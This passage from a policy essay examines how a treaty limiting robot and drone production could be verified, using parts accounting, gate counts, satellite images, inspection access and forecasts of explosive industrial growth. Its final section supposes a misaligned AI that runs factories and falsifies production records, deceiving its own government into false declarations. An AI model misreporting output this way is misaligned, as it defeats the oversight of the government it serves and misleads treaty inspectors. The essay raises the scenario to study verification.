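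That much new construction would be hard to miss, and analysts would have time to notice it. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though it can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries it takes over two years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With monthly images of a site, analysts would have at least six chances to see the work before the factory made any robots.

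Floor space is a much better guide to how much a plant could make than to how much it does make. Agility's factory currently makes only about 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but it could increase its output more than tenfold without any change visible by satellite.

Satellite images also cannot reveal small projects. The 5,000 humanoids that could be built from the missing reducers would need about 56,000 square feet, less than a football pitch, so the images could not compensate for a failure of the parts accounts on that scale.

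Existing factories would be even harder to monitor. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. The plant has 3 million square feet of floor space, enough to make roughly 270,000 humanoids a year at the same density. An analyst might notice that finished cars had stopped leaving, but the building would look much the same. The United States converted car factories to make military vehicles in the Second World War, so this is a realistic way for a country to arm quickly. An agreement would have to treat large vehicle plants as possible robot plants and require owners to report conversions in advance.

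### Asking the people who work there

Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 large factories would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Any of them could tell an inspector about a hidden production line. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for chips, and neither method is specific to chips.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because whether insiders would expose cheating depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. A state as secretive as Iraq in the 1980s could probably keep the people who work on its robots quiet, but a company cheating its own government would find this much harder.

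### Small drones made in workshops

Small military drones are the clearest case where most of these methods fail. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, makers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, increased their output to more than 2 million a year. These makers started in artisan workshops rather than ordinary factories.

A small drone needs no high-precision reducers, so there is no equivalent part to count. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually limit drone production, but manufacturers can expand propeller production much more easily than reducer production. Batteries and cameras are already available in enormous numbers. Satellite images would show nothing unusual about a workshop's roof, and no government would station 30 foreign inspectors outside every workshop.

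Occasional inspections would not help much either. If each workshop made 1,000 drones a year, 2 million drones would come from 2,000 workshops. The OPCW visited 200 industrial sites in 2024. At that pace, inspectors would need ten years to visit each workshop once, and many workshops would have moved by then.

To verify a limit on small drones, inspectors would have to concentrate on storage and training rather than production. A military force needs somewhere to store large numbers of drones and has to train people or AI systems to use them. Inspectors might find a warehouse with 100,000 drones even if they had missed the workshops that made them. But a state could spread its stock among many ordinary buildings, and a force that took its drones straight from the workshop to the front would have few in storage at any time. On present evidence, governments could not verify a limit on small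 drones with anything like the confidence they had in New START.

### Which methods transfer?

The methods are strongest in combination. Parts accounts can raise suspicion about a plant, a gate count can test it, and a register can help to identify the missing robots if anyone sees them. But each depends on some feature of the industry that may not last:

| Method | What inspectors would watch | What it would show | Main condition for success |
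|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | AI chips and data centres | Where large amounts of AI computing are, and roughly how owners use them | Few companies can make the chips, and inspectors can enter data centres |
| Material accountancy | Reducers and other scarce parts | Whether parts for a significant number of robots are missing | The parts stay scarce, and robots cannot easily do without them |
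| Unique identifiers and notifications | Humanoids, other large mobile robots and large drones | Whether a machine that somebody sees is on the declared list | States agree on what counts, and numbers are hard to copy |
| Portal monitoring | Gates of large robot plants | How many robots leave, and how many parts go in | A few big plants make most of the robots |
| Overhead images | New factories and extensions | Stage of construction and the most a plant could make | Large-scale production needs large new buildings |
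| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff of robot and parts makers | Hidden production lines or false records | Staff know what is happening and can speak safely |
| Short inspections | Smaller plants and drone stores | Whether a site matches its declaration | The number of sites is small enough for the inspectors available |

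## Could inspectors tell a military buildup from ordinary industry, and would governments let them in?

Most of these methods count things, but a limit on armed robots depends on what the robots are for, and the same production line may make robots for warehouses and for an army. Inspectors would have to see more of the plant to tell the two apart, which would give the host government more reason to keep inspectors out.

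### Telling uses apart, and keeping secrets apart

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little about whether states can limit it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables instead of that label.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell an object's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are made the same way, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. In the 1920s, for example, battleships had heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships lacked, and shipyards built the two kinds of ship differently.

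Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear reactors are important but have few uses and are separate from other industry, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks. Aircraft have many uses, so inspecting one kind can reveal secrets about others.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated into the military and the civilian economy, closer inspection reveals more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both variables and found that agreements almost always failed where both problems were present, a combination they call the "dead zone".

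They rate missiles, biotechnology and drones directly. In their appendix, they also rate high-performance computers and industrial manufacturing as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. These ratings are the nearest guide to data centres and robot plants.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easily, because space rockets don't launch from hardened silos | Narrowly, since long-range rockets only deliver warheads or launch spacecraft |
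| Fermenters | Hardly, because one tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | Very widely in industry, but narrowly as weapons |
| Data centres | The large ones are visible, but one cluster can serve companies, scientists and spies | Very widely |
| Robot plants | Hardly, unless the plant itself fits the weapons | Widely for industrial arms, hardly at all yet for humanoids |
| Drone plants | Fairly easily for large armed drones, hardly for small ones | Very widely, in armies and in business |

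Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. For satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. They began as specialised machines with obvious purposes, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times.

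Humanoid robots are at an early stage of the path that satellites followed. Few do useful work yet, so inspectors at a plant that makes them would learn little about a country's army or economy. That will change if armies and factories come to depend on the robots. Inspections are therefore probably easiest to agree on now, although this is also when governments have the least reason to want them.

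Vaynman and Volpe's evidence has limits. They rate each technology only as high or low, which takes judgement. The one agreement states reached in the dead zone, on biological weapons, counts in favour of the theory because it has no proper verification. They concede that governments had little reason to limit general manufacturing, so the absence of treaties on it is not evidence that inspection would fail.

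#### Germany's factories after 1918

Inspectors have tried to separate military from civilian manufacturing before. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's arms production after the First World War, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe recount in their appendix that Allied inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery designed for making war material, such as gun lathes. Many machines could do either job. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

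British and French officials nonetheless believed that the inspections as a whole had worked. Both judgements can be right, because an inspector who keeps coming back doesn't have to classify every lathe correctly. But Germany could not refuse the visits because it had lost a war.

### What does access give away?

A state that could refuse inspections would worry about what else the inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control. The transparency each side needs to trust that the other is complying can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race.

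A government may obstruct inspectors even when it has no active weapons programme to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

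Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed that its weapons stocks had run dangerously low. The head of the navy's ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared the effect on France, a friendly country that was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

#### The condition for a deal

Coe and Vaynman set out the problem as a model in which one state might build weapons secretly and the other monitors it. Leaving out their discounting of future gains, the first state will keep its promise if:

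λG − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S

Here λ is the chance that a secret buildup succeeds within a given period, G is the gain if it does, and k is the cost of the buildup. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an unfinished buildup, and S is what the cheating side loses if the deal collapses. The term in square brackets is the total chance of losing the deal, since the other side also discovers the buildup if it succeeds.

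Suppose λ is 0.2, and G, k and S are 50, 2 and 10 in some common unit. Cheating then has an expected benefit of 8 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ. The state will comply only if τ, the chance that monitoring catches a buildup, is at least 0.75.

Access can also reveal so much that the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that happens at the level of access needed for a 60 per cent chance of detection, and the deal requires a higher chance, no agreement is possible without revealing too much. A new instrument could make an agreement possible by raising the chance to 75 per cent without revealing anything more.

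#### A plant with two customers

A plant might make 100,000 robots a year and sell 80,000 to warehouses and 20,000 to its country's army. If a treaty limited the army to 20,000 new robots a year, a rival would want to know whether some of the "warehouse" robots were also going to the army.

| Access | What it would help to show | What the rival could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and published figures | The plant's approximate capacity | Little that it didn't already know |
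| A count at the gates | How many robots leave | How fast the country could replace losses in a war |
| Serial numbers and delivery records | Which robots went to which customers | Where army units are, and how many robots each has |
| Visits to the production line | Whether workers are fitting weapons | The design, the bottlenecks and the best places to sabotage |
| Inspection of the software | What the robots can do | Faults that might disable every robot running it |

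The delivery records would be the most useful evidence in this case, but also some of the most dangerous to hand over. Limiting inspectors to the warehouse line would not solve the problem. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspectors at civilian drone factories would see part of the production base that an army would rely on in wartime. An enemy could then target those factories, and a commercial competitor could copy designs such as the power system.

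Coe and Vaynman suggest inspecting a stage of production that involves few other secrets. They compare a ban on making nuclear material, which requires inspecting a few large and mostly civilian plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could require searching many military bases. For robots, this favours keeping accounts of joints and gears at the companies that make them, since those companies may not know which robots are for the army.

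### How the Biological Weapons Convention ended up without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from making or keeping biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

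In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley attributed the failure partly to the physical nature of biotechnology and partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

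Commercial confidentiality mattered because a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows best. An inspector could carry the strain away on a swab. Companies also worried that a visit would attract suspicion even if the inspectors found nothing.

Biodefence raised a similar fear about military secrets. Governments grow dangerous germs to test vaccines and detectors, which an outsider may find hard to distinguish from weapons research. A full account of the work would also show an enemy which germs a country could not yet defend against. In one of its secret projects, the United States built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to learn what traces such a plant would leave.

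The dispute over export controls had little to do with inspection. A group of mostly Western states restricted sales of germs and equipment that could be used for weapons. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen those restrictions, and the group wanted to keep them.

American officials objected that the draft would not catch cheats and that it would endanger military and commercial secrets. Both objections can hold at once in Coe and Vaynman's model, because inspectors can need more access to be useful than a government can safely give. Commercial secrecy alone can't explain the collapse, since the chemical industry had similar worries and still accepted inspections. The chemical talks had the advantage that few military units handled chemical weapons, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces.

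A robot agreement could run into all three problems. Manufacturers would want to protect their software, armies would want to hide how they defend against enemy robots, and a government under chip export controls might refuse to let inspectors in unless those controls were lifted.

### Can inspectors see less and still learn enough?

#### Managed access

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree on what to hide during a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of a sample to whether particular chemicals are present. Inspectors can also choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

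In the robot plant, the host could put a screen around the army's line and let inspectors pick 50 finished warehouse robots to examine. This would protect the military design, but a host that wanted to cheat could hide extra army robots behind the same screen. The host therefore has to offer other evidence about what it covers, such as a count of the parts that went in. Managed access works best when the inspectors' question is narrow. It is much easier to establish this way how many warheads are under a set of covers than what a factory is for.

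#### Counting only at the gates

Inspectors could also check only what enters and leaves the plant, as they did at Votkinsk. This would keep the design, software and layout secret but reveal the plant's output, which an army may care more about hiding. Britain's fear between the wars was about quantities, which counting goods at the gate would have revealed.

One remedy is a counter that reports only when production passes the treaty limit. If the limit were 20,000 army robots a year, the rival would not learn whether the true figure was 5,000 or 19,000. Both governments would have to trust the counter, and it would still need a way to recognise an army robot.

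#### Separating the signal from the secret

The United States faced a similar problem during negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. It first proposed inspections of missile-related sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The two countries settled on the gate monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna instead. The Votkinsk scanner did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles, and both governments came to see the risk as tolerable.

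Daley wants designers of AI agreements to aim for the same result, and calls it "filterability". A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI data centres against a determined state.

AI also makes the leaks worse. Software could combine weekly counts from a robot plant with satellite images, job advertisements and suppliers' accounts to work out when the plant runs short of parts, even if the counts look harmless on their own. A rival could also store counts that reveal little now and analyse them again years later with better software. That risk is a good argument for requiring fewer reports and deleting old ones.

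#### Looking for weapons on the outside

Inspectors may not need to understand a machine if they can see that it is armed. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most of them have no room for a crew. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists other visible signs, including bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points for weapons under an aircraft's wings. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) suggests limits on size, weight and payload, which inspectors could also check from the outside.

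These signs work well for large drones and armed ground vehicles but poorly for humanoids, because a robot with hands good enough for human tools may also be able to pick up a rifle. A plant could make 100,000 such robots without fitting any weapons. Altmann also thinks it is too late for a complete ban, since about 40 countries already have armed drones.

Inspectors also can't tell from the outside whether a machine chooses its own targets. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software can't do this, and an army could install a new version after the inspectors left. They propose checking attacks afterwards instead. The army would keep a full record of each attack and give inspectors only a short code calculated from it, which by itself reveals nothing about the battle. If inspectors later asked for the record, they could recalculate the code, and it wouldn't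 match if the record had been altered.

This is a clever way to protect secrets, but it verifies how weapons are used, not how many a country is making. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend focusing on behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone, and they accept that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That makes the approach poorly suited to cases where the fear is a sudden attack by a large robot force.

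#### Banning the civilian version too

A cruder solution is to limit civilian and military machines together. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars. Nobody would have had to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, but every country would have lost the economic value of lorries. AI 2040's special zones are a milder version of this idea. Countries would still lose a lot economically if robots turned out to be as useful as lorries.

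### Would governments agree, and would it last?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

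More recent history is discouraging. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. They counted agreements in which an independent body or another state could check compliance:

| Decade | New agreements with verification |
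|---|---|
| 1990s | 17 |
| 2000s | 0 |
| 2010s | 2, including New START |

The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint, and its categories seem loose. For example, it lists the SALT talks as an achievement of independent inspection, although the superpowers monitored SALT I with their own satellites. The fall from 17 to zero is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain. But the table counts only new agreements, and inspectors still visit nuclear and chemical plants under older treaties.

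Panda and McKeon argue that domestic and international politics have limited nuclear verification more than technology has. Recent treaty breakdowns support their argument, since Russia suspended New START and the United States left Open Skies for reasons other than a technical failure in counting warheads or taking aerial photographs. In an example from outside arms control, IPG-Journal notes that many European countries rejected Huawei's 5G equipment for political reasons, even though the Chinese company had offered in 2018 to open its source code to outside checks.

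Coe and Vaynman instead think domestic opposition to arms control is strong largely because inspections that are safe to accept are often too weak to satisfy sceptics. If so, better instruments can reduce that opposition, as the missile scanner helped to do in the 1980s. But the Soviet leadership was also rethinking its security when the scanner arrived, and neither change would probably have been enough alone.

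Baker's more hopeful account, in which states replaced weak verification systems with stronger ones, shows only that good systems can work once governments want them. The count of new agreements suggests that governments have rarely wanted them since the 1990s. Robots are also a harder case than most of Baker's examples. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and an army that could replace soldiers with robots would value the robots highly.

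Egel and Vaynman, in a 2021 article in War on the Rocks, found that states have reached arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the opportunity often comes from political change inside a country, such as a new leader, which can persuade a suspicious rival to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. These opportunities are hard to predict and may be short, so a government that wanted to use one would need a tested gate scanner and draft access rules ready in advance. It could start with one plant on each side, as the missile treaty did.

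## Could monitoring keep pace with fast-growing production?

Monitoring one plant on each side would be a manageable start. But some forecasters expect the number of robots to double every year or faster once AI systems can run factories, and a list of plants might be out of date before inspectors had finished checking it.

### How fast could production grow?

Forethought's note on the "industrial explosion", by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that this would bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Workers would become about twice as productive, firms would run about three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI had taken over office jobs.

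In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, so growth can continue. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of this growth by comparing factories' output with their physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital, so they would need roughly two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Skilful AI management might shorten this to about a year. The estimate is loose, and one passage of the note gives "a few years" instead. For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

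The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, including more machines. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that living things can multiply that fast, but they don't show that machines able to build factories could.

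In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast American industry as a whole could grow if machines did all the work and owners reinvested everything. He uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium, and other tables that list the equipment each industry holds. He finds that output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

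The economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder finds that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

The result depends on how hard the machines work and how well the methods suit them:

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
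| Today's methods, with plants at emergency production levels | 1.2 years |
| Today's methods, with every plant running non-stop | 9 months |
| Methods redesigned for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The first two rows come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and the third from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. All three account for construction time but not consumption. In one of Binder's examples, including consumption would lengthen the first two figures to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

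### Would growth really be that fast?

Davidson and Hadshar's robot stage and Binder's forecast both assume AI that can do most human work, including controlling robots. Binder says current systems are not close to this.

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a chain in which every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, a rate at which output would take about 28 years to double. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060.

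Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This reply addresses a shortage of workers better than a shortage of suitable skills. Most of the disagreement arises because Jones and Tonetti ask how automation spreads, while Binder asks what happens after it is complete. He accepts that slow growth is a reasonable forecast for anyone who doubts that automation will be complete.

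Companies may also be slow to adopt AI and robots. Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by a few years without stopping it. That delay is small compared with the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive, which could be 2030 or 2050, but it would help inspectors a lot because they could use the extra years to test their instruments.

Binder expects that if governments regulate the robots, production will move to wherever the rules are looser, and argues that a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that didn't. With output doubling yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. This is a strong argument against one country holding back alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the main producers. Such an agreement would need verification that kept pace with the growth.

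### Growth during a delay

During a delay *T*, capacity with a doubling time *D* grows by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*D*)

If capacity doubles every 12 months and the inspectors' information is six months old, capacity has grown by a factor of about 1.4 since that information was collected. If capacity doubles every month, it has doubled six times and grown by a factor of 64.

| Doubling time | One-month delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
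|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

The IAEA's yearly material balances belong in the last column and New START's six-monthly databases in the middle one. New START also gave a party only five days to report that it had loaded a missile. Capacity that doubles yearly grows by just 1 per cent in five days.

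Open Skies flights could also have been frequent enough, since Russia and Belarus had to accept up to 42 a year, or about one every nine days. But members set the quotas only once a year. If the number of plants doubled during that year, the same number of flights would have to cover twice as many plants by the end of it.

Outdated information is less of a problem when growth follows a published plan. If a company declares that it will open ten plants by June, inspectors can check for ten plants in June. Undeclared growth is the greater danger. Iraq hid its enrichment programme for about ten years, and a hidden robot industry that doubled every year for ten years would grow 1,024-fold. An industry that large would be much harder to hide than the workshop it started from, so it would probably be discovered sooner, but perhaps only after it had grown large enough to matter.

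### When do periodic inspections stop being useful?

If the total delay equals one doubling time, half of the capacity that now exists did not exist at the last check. That is a reasonable upper limit for periodic inspection. A government with a small margin of safety would need to act sooner. If it can tolerate growth by a factor *M*, the total delay must be shorter than *D* × log₂*M*:

| Doubling time | Longest delay if 25% growth is tolerable | Longest delay if a doubling is tolerable |
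|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.7 months | 2 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 months | 1 year |
| 6 months | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 10 days | 1 month |

The total delay includes the time governments take to respond. Even the unusually short X-ray dispute at Votkinsk kept the scanner out of use for two to three months. Inspections in Iran stopped in June 2025, and the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council 15 months later. In 15 months, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.4 if it doubled every year, and by a factor of nearly 33,000 if it doubled every month.

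With production doubling every year, yearly inspections would fail even if governments responded immediately. Quarterly inspections might work if governments responded within weeks. If production doubled every month, inspectors' visits could no longer be the main check.

An inspection schedule that worked when governments signed an agreement could fail later, because robots may become cheaper to make as production grows, and production would then grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings in the number of robots, and that number at first doubled once a year, the doubling time would fall to six months after three years and to three months a year and a half later. An agreement would have to tie the frequency of inspections to the measured growth rate.

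### More plants, the same inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate can make 200 visits a year, as many as the OPCW made to industrial sites in 2024. At first there are 200 plants, and five of them are secretly making weapons. If the number of plants doubles every year but the number of cheats and visits stays the same, the inspectors' chances fall quickly:

| Years later | Plants | Share visited in a year | Chance of visiting at least one of the five |
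|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3% | 15% |

Random visits would still expose widespread cheating, as under New START. Five plants may also matter less once every army has far more robots. A small secret force is most dangerous where it could do decisive damage no matter how large the other side's army is.

To keep visiting every plant, the inspectorate would have to double its staff every year too. Binder forecasts fast growth because factories can make robot workers, but nobody can manufacture experienced human inspectors. The problem would be much smaller if companies built bigger plants instead of more of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds the opposite trend, toward more and smaller sites, especially troublesome for AI chips. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, inspectors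 have to consider more of these small sites, and the search for hidden ones is the first part of enforcement to fail.

### Instruments that stay in the plant

Continuous monitoring removes the wait between visits. Cameras and gate counters could send data every day, and the plant could report its stock of parts as it changed, much as some nuclear plants already do. Baker and colleagues suggest that cameras in data centres could also reveal tampering with other monitoring equipment.

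Continuous monitoring would help only partly, because it speeds up detection but not the response. If governments inspect every six months and take three months to respond, the delay can reach nine months. Continuous monitoring would cut it to three. If production doubles every year, growth during the delay would fall from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2, a useful improvement. If production doubles every month, it would still grow by a factor of 8 during the delay, down from 512. To respond faster, governments would have to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm, for example that a plant stops production until inspectors have visited.

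Inspectors would also have to install instruments as fast as new plants are built. If the number of plants doubles every year, they would have to install as many sets in the next year as in all previous years combined. The simplest rule would forbid a new plant from starting production until its instruments were running.

Software could compare satellite images of every plant daily, which human analysts could not do for thousands of sites. But it would have to raise very few false alarms. Daily checks of 6,400 plants come to about 2.3 million a year. If inspectors can follow up only 200 alarms a year, the software can raise a false alarm in at most about one check in 11,700. The actual limit is somewhat looser, since inspectors could dismiss repeated alarms about the same harmless shed. They would still have to decide whether to trust the software.

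Better technology may also help cheats. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that detects secret weapons work and technology that makes such work easier. In its fastest scenario, the technology that aids secret work initially doubles in capability every seven months. The model assumes that the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent, but a treaty could not safely rely on so low a chance.

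### Limiting construction starts

An agreement could limit how many plants each country starts to build, instead of how many robots it makes, so that inspectors learn about new capacity before it exists. If a plant takes six months to build, seeing its foundations gives inspectors six months' notice, which offsets a six-month delay in monitoring.

A fixed limit would also stop growth from compounding. A country with 100 plants that could start 20 more a year would have about 200 after five years. If it doubled its plants every year instead, it would have 3,200. Under the limit, inspectors would have only 20 new sites to visit each year, and could check each one while it was still being built. Baker and colleagues propose a similar check for data centres, to make sure that nobody builds a hidden room into them. It is based on the IAEA's practice of comparing a plant with its declared design.

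Construction time also limits how fast an economy can grow. Binder's third part includes a simple model in which new equipment adds to output only after a lag. With a six-month lag, monthly doublings would require factories to produce 64 times as much new capital as they would if new plants opened immediately. Monthly doublings are therefore plausible only if plants take weeks to build, in which case construction would give only weeks of warning.

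The main loophole in a limit on construction starts is existing plants. A factory that runs 40 hours a week could in principle run for 168, more than four times as long, without any new construction. Owners could also convert car factories. The limit would need to cover conversions and be combined with a count of output at the factory gates.

### Watching the slowest inputs

Some inputs cannot grow as fast as robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition from today's economy and finds that electricity supply takes about four years to double at first, then roughly two years to double again. Power stations need a lot of capital, and the economy already uses so much power that there is little to redirect. At a four-year doubling time, a six-month-old figure understates supply by only about 8 per cent.

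Electricity use would therefore be a good guide to the size of the whole automated economy, but not of an army. Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, a force of 100,000 robots would need 100 megawatts, about 8 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimate for the computers at Colossus 2 alone. A government could also divert that much power from civilian factories without building anything.

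Machine tools are closer to the robots. They would be in short supply at first, so inspectors could learn a lot by recording who bought them, as they did in Iraq. But Binder finds that machinery output could double within months, because a fast-growing economy would put so much of its investment into machinery. Inspectors would have to start keeping records before machine tools were making large numbers of other machine tools.

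Advanced chips might remain scarce for longer. A reader of Binder's first part argued that chip production could be the main limit on growth. Binder doubts this but says he has not investigated it in detail. If the reader is right, inspectors could use the chip supply to estimate the maximum number of capable robots a country could run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. This works because very few companies can make the chips. The same approach would work for robots only until robot factories could supply their own parts.

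### Slowing the growth to fit the inspectors

If governments cannot shorten the delay enough, they could limit growth instead. With a total delay of six months and a tolerance of 25 per cent, the doubling time has to be at least 19 months, which allows growth of about 56 per cent a year. Plan A's much looser limit of fourfold growth a year permits a doubling every six months, so inspectors and governments would have less than two months to notice a violation and stop it.

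## What changes if AI systems run the factories and keep the records?

Slower growth would give inspectors more time to check what a government declares. But nuclear, chemical and missile treaties assume that the government knows what it has, even if it wants to hide some of it. If a misaligned AI system ran a country's factories and kept their records, it could deceive the government too, which could then make a false declaration in good faith.

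Suppose a ministry declares 20,000 armed robots because the AI that runs the plants reports that number, when the true number is 25,000. Officials would answer the inspectors' questions honestly but incorrectly. A foreign intelligence service that read the ministry's messages would find them consistent with the declaration. Iraq's secrets came out partly through a defector who had overseen its weapons programmes, but a deceived government might have nobody who knew enough to defect.

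### Governments that said they didn't know

The nearest real case is South Korea. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, and that the government had found out only in June 2004. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records South Korea's account that only the institute's president had authorised the work and that about 14 scientists took part. They produced just 200 milligrams, though some of it was enriched to 77 per cent. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the responsible ministry broke the country's reporting obligations out of ignorance.

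To outsiders, this ignorance looked much like concealment. South Korea had refused two IAEA requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, and had repeatedly said that the research used no nuclear material. Inspectors can't easily prove what a minister did or didn't know. The Arms Control Association reported that the agency's board expressed "serious concern" but welcomed South Korea's later cooperation and did not refer the country to the Security Council.

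An older South Korean experiment shows how physical evidence can expose false records. In April and May 1982, scientists in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study how to separate plutonium. A stock list dated 31 May 1982 showed the assembly in the reactor core, and a report the following year wrote it off as unirradiated. In 1997 the IAEA found, in samples from the site, two particles that did not fit any declared activity. South Korea admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after further samples confirmed the finding, and said the government had not known about this work either.

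The INF Treaty produced a more ambiguous case. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed them all while American inspectors watched, but in March 1990 East Germany acknowledged that it had 24 more. Some American officials thought Moscow had lost track of them, while others suspected that the Soviet military had kept a reserve. Less than two weeks before East Germany's admission, the American government had told Congress that the treaty was meeting its goal "under condition of strict verification", according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990).

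A deceived government should at least want to know the truth. South Korea gave inspectors records, samples and access to its scientists after it admitted the experiments. But a government that received a worrying report about an AI-run factory might first ask the factory's AI to explain the report.

### What would inspectors still know if the records were false?

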